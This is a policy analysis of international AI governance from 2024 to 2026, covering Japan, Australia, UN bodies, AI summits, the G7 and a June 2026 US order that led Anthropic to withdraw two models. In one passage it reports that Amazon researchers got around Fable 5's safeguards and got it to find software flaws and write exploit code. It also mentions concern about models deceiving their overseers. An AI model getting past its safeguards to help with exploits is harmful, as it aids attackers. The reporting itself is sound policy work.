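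American pressure is an unlikely explanation for Japan's lighter AI law, given the dates. In February 2024 a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models. The government then moved towards a lighter law while Biden was president and the United States was promoting AI safety. It set up an expert panel in the summer of 2024, which published draft conclusions that December and the final version on 4 February 2025, a week before Vance's speech.

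The panel's reasons were mainly domestic. Japan was behind in developing and using AI. A 2024 government white paper found that only about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Many people were also uneasy about the technology, so the panel wanted the government to be able to investigate problems. It thought existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with most harms, and that new restrictions should be a last resort. Voluntary guidelines may not be enough for the most capable models, but Japan had chosen them before Washington asked for lighter rules.

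Japan signed its own Technology Prosperity Deal on 28 October 2025, a day before South Korea. The memorandum supports "pro-innovation" AI policies and joint promotion of AI exports, and also covers quantum computing and fusion energy, among other subjects. It did not shape Japan's AI Promotion Act, which had been fully in force for eight weeks. The memorandum mostly added an export partnership and a public statement that the two governments agreed on AI policy. A future Japanese government that wanted stricter rules might have to explain them to Washington because of that statement, though it would not be legally barred from adopting them.

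The memorandum also provides for cooperation between Japan's AI Safety Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Japan founded its institute in February 2024 within a government technology agency. The institute publishes guides on evaluating AI systems and attacking them to find weaknesses, and it works with other countries on common methods. It has kept "safety" in its name, and the national AI plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025 called for strengthening it. Nothing in these arrangements suggests that Washington wanted the institute closed. The American side seems to have preferred to steer the cooperation towards standards and exports.

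### Australia

Australia came closer than Japan to passing a strict AI law. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Organisations would have had duties including managing risks, testing their systems, keeping records, letting people challenge decisions and having someone check their compliance. Husic's paper offered three ways to make the guardrails law, from amending existing laws one by one to passing a single AI act.

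American technology companies objected early to Australia's rules on AI, social media and streaming. SBS News' *Australian social media rules deemed 'digital trade barriers'* reports that their lobby named the rules as unfair barriers while Trump was preparing a second round of tariffs. In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the Australian government abandoned the guardrails and chose to rely instead on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, and on the regulators already enforcing them.

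The government said these laws already covered much of the danger and that it wanted to encourage investment and wider use of AI. A domestic campaign also lay behind this choice. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an official economic adviser, had recommended pausing the guardrails until the government finished checking existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Husic, the guardrails' main champion, had lost his cabinet post in May after the election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less committed to them. Husic kept arguing for an AI act as a backbencher.

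The American lobbying may have made ministers slightly more cautious, but other decisions from the same period suggest it was not decisive. Technology companies had asked for a copyright exception that would have let AI developers train on Australian works without permission, and the government ruled it out in October 2025. It also kept several platform and media rules that Washington criticised much more openly than it criticised the guardrails.

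Since 10 December 2025, large social networks have had to keep out Australians under 16. By mid-January they had restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch. In November 2025 parliament also required large streaming services to invest in Australian programmes. De Silva's *US gripes over Aussie TV, social media and drug rules* reported that USTR objected to both measures in its 2026 report, along with Australia's news rules, its scheme for subsidised medicines and its limits on meat imports. On streaming, USTR relayed American industry's complaint of a "narrow, outdated definition of Australian content", as quoted by Shepparton News.

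The government then added a charge on large social networks and search engines that companies can reduce by paying for news. It did so because Meta had resisted renewing its payments to Australian publishers under a 2021 law, as the Reuters Institute recounts. The charge somewhat resembles a digital services tax but gives companies a strong incentive to make deals with publishers. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, four months after Greer had said he wanted "outcomes" from Australia. CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) notes that ministers made several late changes, though not the ones the industry most wanted.

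Australia's assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said the country's 2.75% Big Tech news levy "would stack up" against a Section 301 investigation because it applied regardless of a company's country of origin (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*). American officials had already rejected that argument when the EU made it. The pressure group Americans for Tax Reform called the levy a "shakedown" and asked USTR to investigate it.

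Australia was perhaps freer to resist American pressure than South Korea was, because its exports faced only a 10% general tariff in 2025, the lowest rate Trump offered, and it had less to gain from a deal. The under-16 rule was also popular with voters, while few people outside government, industry and research were following the guardrails. Fear of Washington seems unlikely to have been Australia's main motive, since it gave up AI rules that American officials had seldom criticized in public and kept platform rules that they had criticized a great deal.

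Australia also announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, a week before ministers dropped the guardrails, with A$29.9 million of funding and a planned start in early 2026. It had promised one at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and had joined the international network without having one. The institute's job is to monitor and test advanced AI, share what it learns with regulators and advise the government on gaps in the law. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and without the guardrails there is no general AI law for its findings to help enforce.

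## American objections at AI summits and the United Nations, July 2025 to July 2026

At international meetings, American officials objected to the governance of AI itself, whereas in bargaining over national laws they complained mostly about platforms, data and taxes. Other governments could drop wording the United States disliked to win its signature, or keep the wording and go ahead without it. They went ahead without it at the United Nations, but in New Delhi in February 2026 they and the United States signed a declaration that did not contain the word "safety".

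### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House finished its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. The third part, on diplomacy, starts with exports. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of American AI, from chips and models to applications and standards. Federal bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help sell them to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The administration reasoned that if American companies did not meet the demand, allies would buy from rivals and come to depend on them.

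Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argued that the plan treated the rest of the world as a market and that allies might be disappointed that it offered them no incentives. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, did consider the export packages an incentive, but a limited one, because US export controls restrict what companies can sell.

The administration also criticised international bodies including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It said too many of their efforts had advocated "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also said Chinese companies had influenced some of this work to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats were to argue in these bodies for approaches that "promote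 innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The complaint about China fits the UN better than the G7, which China does not belong to. The administration was probably bothered by the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. G7 members, including the United States under Biden, adopted that code in 2023, so Washington was partly objecting to something it had agreed with its closest allies.

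The administration did want allies to act together on some subjects. It asked them to copy American export controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies could not, and it suggested tariffs on allies that backfilled. It preferred to coordinate these controls through small groups of countries rather than treaty bodies. It also wanted allies to adopt checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which can catch someone trying to make a pathogen. At home, it told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, to test whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The administration therefore still accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but it wanted American agencies to do most of the testing and wanted international cooperation mainly against adversaries.

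### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments would discuss policy. The EU's speaker welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the resolution pass, though it could have demanded a recorded vote and voted against it. It did both that day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, casting the only vote against.

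American officials were much more hostile a month later. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, a US ally, chaired the debate while his government was negotiating its trade deal with Trump. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Council members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national governments, so Kratsios was not alone in preferring national rules.

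The UN launched the dialogue the next day anyway. Its subjects include the safe development of AI, help for developing countries and ways to make national rules compatible, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This agenda falls far short of centralised control. Axios (2025) wrote that the American position could leave the United States out of any global agreement on how to deal with a disaster caused by AI.

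When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States this time insisted on a vote, which it lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, AP (2026) reported. Australia, Canada and South Korea also joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine joined the same statement and said it had abstained because the list included a Russian expert.

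Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel a "significant overreach" and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". This misdescribes the panel, whose members review existing research, write one report a year and cannot regulate anyone.

A more careful objection would be that a report with the UN's name on it may later become the basis for rules, and that authoritarian governments have some influence over who writes it. Lovelace complained that the selection had not been transparent. Britain seems to have had a milder version of the same worry, since its representative asked the panel to publish its working methods, including how it would handle evidence and disagreements. But the panel has two American and two Chinese members, and all 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after three of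 its bodies reviewed them.

The allies did not visibly try to win American support by removing "risks" from the panel's task. They had little reason to, since the United States has no veto in the General Assembly and the vote did them no political harm at home. Washington does not appear to have threatened anyone over the vote.

The dialogue was due to hold its first annual session in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good conference. Its co-chairs were El Salvador and Estonia, a NATO member with more reason than most to stay on good terms with Washington. Other governments could hold the dialogue without American consent because it is a forum for discussion, but they would find it much harder to agree on anything that affected the leading AI developers, most of which are American.

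### The network of safety institutes drops "safety"

Going ahead without the United States was less attractive for the international network of AI safety institutes, because the United States had been its first chair and American companies made most of the models the institutes wanted to test.

The network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, with CAISI as host. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities". *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document used the word "re-focus".

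The British government did not say which member had proposed the change. The circumstances suggest that the United States wanted it, but Britain may have wanted it too. Both countries had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and CAISI often describes its work as "measurement science". The institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea accepted the removal of "safety" from the network's name, though they kept the word in their own.

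Since the network changed its name, its members have concentrated on common methods for testing AI models. Their earlier aims were broader. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), they set out to help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing them. They planned to research those risks, build common testing methods, agree on how to interpret the results, and involve countries at every level of development.

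The first product, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, appeared in February 2026. It lists eight points on which the members agreed. For example, evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and check models in several languages. This advice is sound, and it applies equally to tests of dangerous abilities.

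The network's members did not settle whether evaluators should use "risk models", theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some participants correctly pointed out that many tests do not measure risk, but in 2024 linking test results to possible harms was almost the network's whole purpose.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first full guidance in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. Under the guidance, evaluators first define the ability they want to measure, then pick a test that measures it. They also check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

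The next step is "capability elicitation", which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, for instance by rewording questions that it refuses or misunderstands. Without this step, an evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the question was poorly suited to that model. The evaluator should also compare the automatic grades with human judgement on a sample of answers.

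Most of the tests that matter for severe risks are outside the guidance:

- attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents that use tools over long tasks
- studies of how much a model helps a person to do something, compared with an internet search
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do

Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had worried about models that help people make weapons and models that deceive their overseers. Studies of how much a model helps its users test the first danger most directly, and tests of a model's tendencies are relevant to the second. The network called both areas important and said it might cover them later. It had a reasonable excuse for starting with automated tests, which are inexpensive and which new evaluators will probably run first.

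Britain coordinates the network, but CAISI had a large influence on this work, and the United States wrote much of the material it started from. The guidance builds on a draft by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". NIST describes CAISI's aims in the network in the Action Plan's words, including "reflect American values", and promises that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests".

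Joint testing was the first area in which the United States stepped back. The network has run three joint tests. American experts helped to lead the first, in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant in that second test. The test was published on 10 February 2025, only three weeks after Trump returned to office, so the American absence is poor evidence of a new policy.

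The third is better evidence. It examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or assist cyberattacks. The European Commission announced the results when the network met in Vancouver in 2025, before the network changed its name. UK AISI again lists nine participants, and the United States is again not among them.

The other nine therefore showed that they could test models together without American experts, but they do not seem to have continued. UK AISI's accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings describe workshops, guidance and essays by individual members, and mention no fourth joint test. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

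The members probably gave up the word "safety", and some of the work that went with it, partly to keep the United States involved. That involvement had some value, because the administration that voted against a UN panel of scientists was still hosting meetings of this network and sending its experts. But a network that agrees on how to measure AI without settling whether to measure risk is less useful to a government that needs to know whether a model is dangerous.

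### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley, opened in New Delhi the week after the UN vote. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The endorsers include the United States, Britain, China, all 27 EU members and every country in the network.

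Most of the declaration is about spreading AI through cheaper access, training, scientific cooperation and energy efficiency. In one short section, on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest", and mention a voluntary library of testing tools. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, and there is no mention of the earlier summits, the network or the UN panel.

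| Summit | Dangers in the declaration | What signatories promised about them | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Deliberate misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Shared research and risk-based policies at home | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to the reliability of information | To keep working on these risks and on transparency | Refused |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None by name, only "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific | Signed |

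*For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh et al., describes the same shift in the summits' focus, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

Kratsios led the American delegation. On 20 February he repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The same day the United States and India signed their own declaration, which promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India delayed the summit declaration by a day to collect more signatures, the Oman Observer reported. The United States was among the signatories when it was released on 21 February.

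India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that already included Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Action Plan had recommended this kind of small alliance directed against China.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute saw the American signature as a sign of what was wrong with the text. She said in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) that the agenda was "AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public". She is right that the declaration makes no demands of anyone, but the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration, which also demanded little.

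The wording may help explain the difference. The New Delhi declaration appears to have been written with the American objections in mind. American officials had reportedly disliked the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" in Paris, and the New Delhi text uses neither adjective, with "resilient" and "efficient" in similar roles. Its emphasis on national sovereignty and voluntary measures would also have suited Washington.

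It is harder to say whether anyone removed safety language to get Kratsios to sign. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026) already had the same section on security, word for word, so nobody softened that section in the last days. The draft was labelled "revised", so cuts could have come earlier. India, the host, also had its own reasons to prefer this text, since it wanted a summit about access and development, much as France had wanted one about investment. India probably needed little persuading, and the allies who cared more about safety probably did not think a non-binding declaration was worth a fight.

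Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, which it called too weak on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration has a paragraph on security, which ministers could point to, but it is vaguer on both subjects than anything Britain had said it wanted. Britain's decision to sign when the United States did makes it more likely that a wish to stay close to Washington was part of its decision in Paris.

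### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The French hosts put "safe" first in the theme of a lunch on AI, "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came, along with the heads of smaller developers from Canada, Europe and Japan.

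This time the United States endorsed language about risk. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026), the leaders referred to the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to work with regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In closing remarks published by the G7 Research Group, a university project in Toronto, Macron said the leaders had adopted all nine of the summit's statements unanimously.

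The G7 Research Group found that digital commitments made up a smaller share of all commitments than the 47% in 2025, but thought the substance was better.

The Trump administration could accept this wording without contradicting itself. The leaders created no new institution and left the work to national officials, and the administration already took risks to financial stability and cybersecurity seriously. The allies got an American signature at Evian without dropping the subject of risk, though the reported tasks omit the loss of human control, which had worried governments at Bletchley.

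The allies also had a more urgent request, for access to advanced American models. The week before, an American order had led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all its customers, and the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to such models. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) lists access, regulation and security among the subjects of the talks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said on the way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". An ally asking Washington for access to the best American models is in a weak position to insist on rules for them.

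## Summer 2026: new American controls on models, and EU enforcement

At Evian, allied leaders wanted access restored to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had switched off on 12 June 2026 because of an American order. The Trump administration had told allies for sixteen months not to hold AI back with rules. But that June it set up its own procedure for examining the most capable models before release, and it barred foreigners from using the two Anthropic models for eighteen days. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against the companies that develop such models.

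### The June order

The American change of course began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The model reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to *License to model* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm HSF Kramer.

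Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with three steps:

1. Officials test models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
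3. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get the model early.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model and does not mention allied governments or their safety institutes. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

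### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

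Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, the order removed access to a capability that attackers could still get from a free Chinese model.

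The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that three of the department's advisory opinions held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The department's head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

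On 26 June Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, the Atlantic Council reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The company also promised the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

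On 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It also told the government who the partners were. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that this amounts to licensing without a licensing law. He notes that the government first promised a voluntary procedure, used export controls against one company ten days later, and then found another company willing to delay its launch on request. The term "de facto" is fair, because no developer that watched Anthropic lose its newest product in an afternoon would treat the next request as optional. The arrangement lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable, such as published criteria,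 a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question was especially important to allied safety institutes.

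### What allied users and governments lost

Most people outside the United States lost little in practice, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work, but few hospitals can have come to depend on it that quickly. Some businesses did complain of real harm, including Legion, a legal technology company that sued the US government over its Canadian teams' loss of access.

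Losing access mattered more for cyber defenders. Chatham House recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The access was intended for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. Some companies that had tested the first preview of Mythos, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept their access to that version (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

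Allied governments also learned how little influence they had. Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain from the restriction, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials had indicated they would rather lift the restriction for everyone, which they did with Fable 5. The European Commission also negotiated, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that it had to deal with the White House rather than the company that made the model.

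Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, answered that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Euronews reported that Brussels also complained of discriminatory practices. The rule Brussels objected to did treat people differently by nationality. American trade officials had themselves been calling EU law discriminatory for more than a year.

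Access remained uncertain after the controls ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to the Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (The Next Web). This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought this was only the beginning, arguing that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes asking for early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

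One model is weak evidence of a policy, and Anthropic gave no reason. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, and the institute was still publishing results on OpenAI's models in December. But while the American framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made a commercial choice or followed an instruction. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. That would help if a company were unwilling to share a model, but not if its own government had forbidden it to.

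The EU could have run into that problem. In the spring, when Anthropic was slow to share Mythos, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would use its coming powers to get access if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). If the American controls had lasted until August, Anthropic might have faced a European demand for access that American law barred it from meeting. A company in that position can avoid the conflict by not offering the model in Europe, which would leave European defenders worse off than before.

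### Greenland and the plan for technological independence

The withdrawal frightened European politicians partly because Trump had threatened eight European countries with tariffs in January for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. The tariffs would have started at 10% and risen to 25%, and the countries included Denmark, France, Germany and Britain. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO.

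The dispute over Greenland changed the European argument about technology, even though it had nothing to do with technology. A government facing tariffs over a digital law can consider softening the law, but no change to the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would have satisfied a demand for territory. If Washington was willing to use economic pressure to gain territory, Europeans had to worry about everything they bought from American suppliers, including the cloud services that ran their public offices and the AI models their companies were starting to rely on.

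The Commission's June plan for technological independence drew on that worry, but the idea did not start with Greenland. The Commission had announced plans for a law on cloud computing and AI capacity in April 2025, and Macron warned that November against becoming a "vassal". Greenland seems to have made the idea more urgent and more acceptable to governments that had thought it too French or too expensive, including Denmark's.

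The June cut-off gave advocates of independence the example they had lacked. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, saw the cut-off as a step towards making such actions normal in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the leading European model developer.

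Money and chips limit what the plan can achieve. The EU had told Washington at Turnberry that it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and new European data centres will mostly run on them. A European model on American chips would still protect users from an overnight cut-off, since a supplier cannot easily switch off a chip it has already delivered, but the next generation of models would be at risk if Washington stopped selling chips.

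The American defence policy site War on the Rocks argued that each unpredictable interruption pushes foreign companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. The administration had written its AI Action Plan to prevent such a shift.

### Whether the controls weakened Washington's case

In Paris, Vance urged governments to worry less about risk and let companies build. In April 2025, American officials asked the EU to pause the AI Act. By the summer of 2026, the US government itself wanted to see the most capable models before release, and it had restricted one because of a weakness that had caused no reported harm. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", meaning policy that shapes the industry without stating its rules.

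| | American measures of June 2026 | AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Decided with a classified benchmark | Published computing threshold; the Commission can add others |
| Risks | Mainly hacking | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Government access to the model | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to partners | The AI Office can require it |
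| Notice given to companies | 90 minutes in Anthropic's case | Two years from the law's entry into force to the first possible fine |
| Strongest measure used in 2026 | Licence requirement that led to worldwide withdrawal | Requests for information |

The administration has a reasonable defence. It never denied that advanced AI could help attackers, and in its 2025 Action Plan it told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, to study that risk. The June order addresses hacking, not copyright or the paperwork that American companies disliked in the EU's Code of Practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and a government can consistently hold both views. An American official could also argue that a country's own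 security services have a better claim to see a dangerous model than a foreign regulator does.

Under that defence, Washington can still object that a particular European requirement is wasteful, or that the DMA is aimed at American companies. But it can no longer easily argue that governments should leave frontier models alone until someone is harmed, or that asking for a model before release is hostile to innovation. Anthropic wrote that government involvement in releases needs "a durable, transparent process", and the EU's published rules come closer to that than the American ones.

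It is unclear whether any of this helps the allies. Even if Washington lost the argument, it may have gained leverage, because after June every ally knew it could cut off the best models at short notice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes decisions about access moving out of open politics. That would also leave allies fewer chances to contest them.

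### The Google fine and the Section 301 case

The dispute over platform rules intensified again in July. On 23 July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google, on top of the four large fines of 2025. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He also criticised two recent DMA decisions about Google's search engine and its Android phone system, calling them "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft".

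Those two decisions concern AI, though not its safety. The Commission had opened the proceedings in January, partly to let rival AI assistants use the same Android features as Google's Gemini and to give competitors access to some of Google's search data. A European developer such as Mistral might benefit. Greer has a point that the Commission is making an American company share something valuable with its competitors. The usual answer is that Google controls the phones and search traffic through which most people would discover a rival assistant.

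Greer then turned to the talks on digital rules that had begun in the spring. "But a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire," he said. The Commission had described those talks as a conversation with no concessions on its laws. Greer evidently expected it to stop issuing penalties during the talks, which would have been a concession on enforcement. The fine shows that the Commission either had not agreed to this or had changed its mind. Greer did not mention the AI Act.

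Trump announced that the United States would bring a Section 301 case against the EU. In August the administration also renewed its threat of 100% tariffs over digital services taxes, which the Commission cannot abolish.

A presidential announcement does not by itself start a Section 301 case. Greer would have to open an investigation, and at the usual pace a decision would not be due until the summer of 2027. There was also reason to doubt that the threat would lead to tariffs. Trump had made the same threat after Google's larger fine in September 2025, and nine months later supporters of a case on the DMA were still asking for one. But by then the Supreme Court had taken away the president's quicker tariff power, which made Section 301 the obvious tool.

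### The AI Office gets its powers

The duties of general-purpose model makers had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate. The European Commission dates its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. It can now take these steps against a model maker:

- request information
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the company to reduce a risk
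- fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover
- have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The AI Office planned to use these powers only where talks with companies were not enough. Its "first tool of choice" would still be "technical compliance dialogues", in which it talks with a company's engineers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that a company can now be fined just for refusing a formal request. Companies are therefore under more pressure to cooperate in the talks than they were in July.

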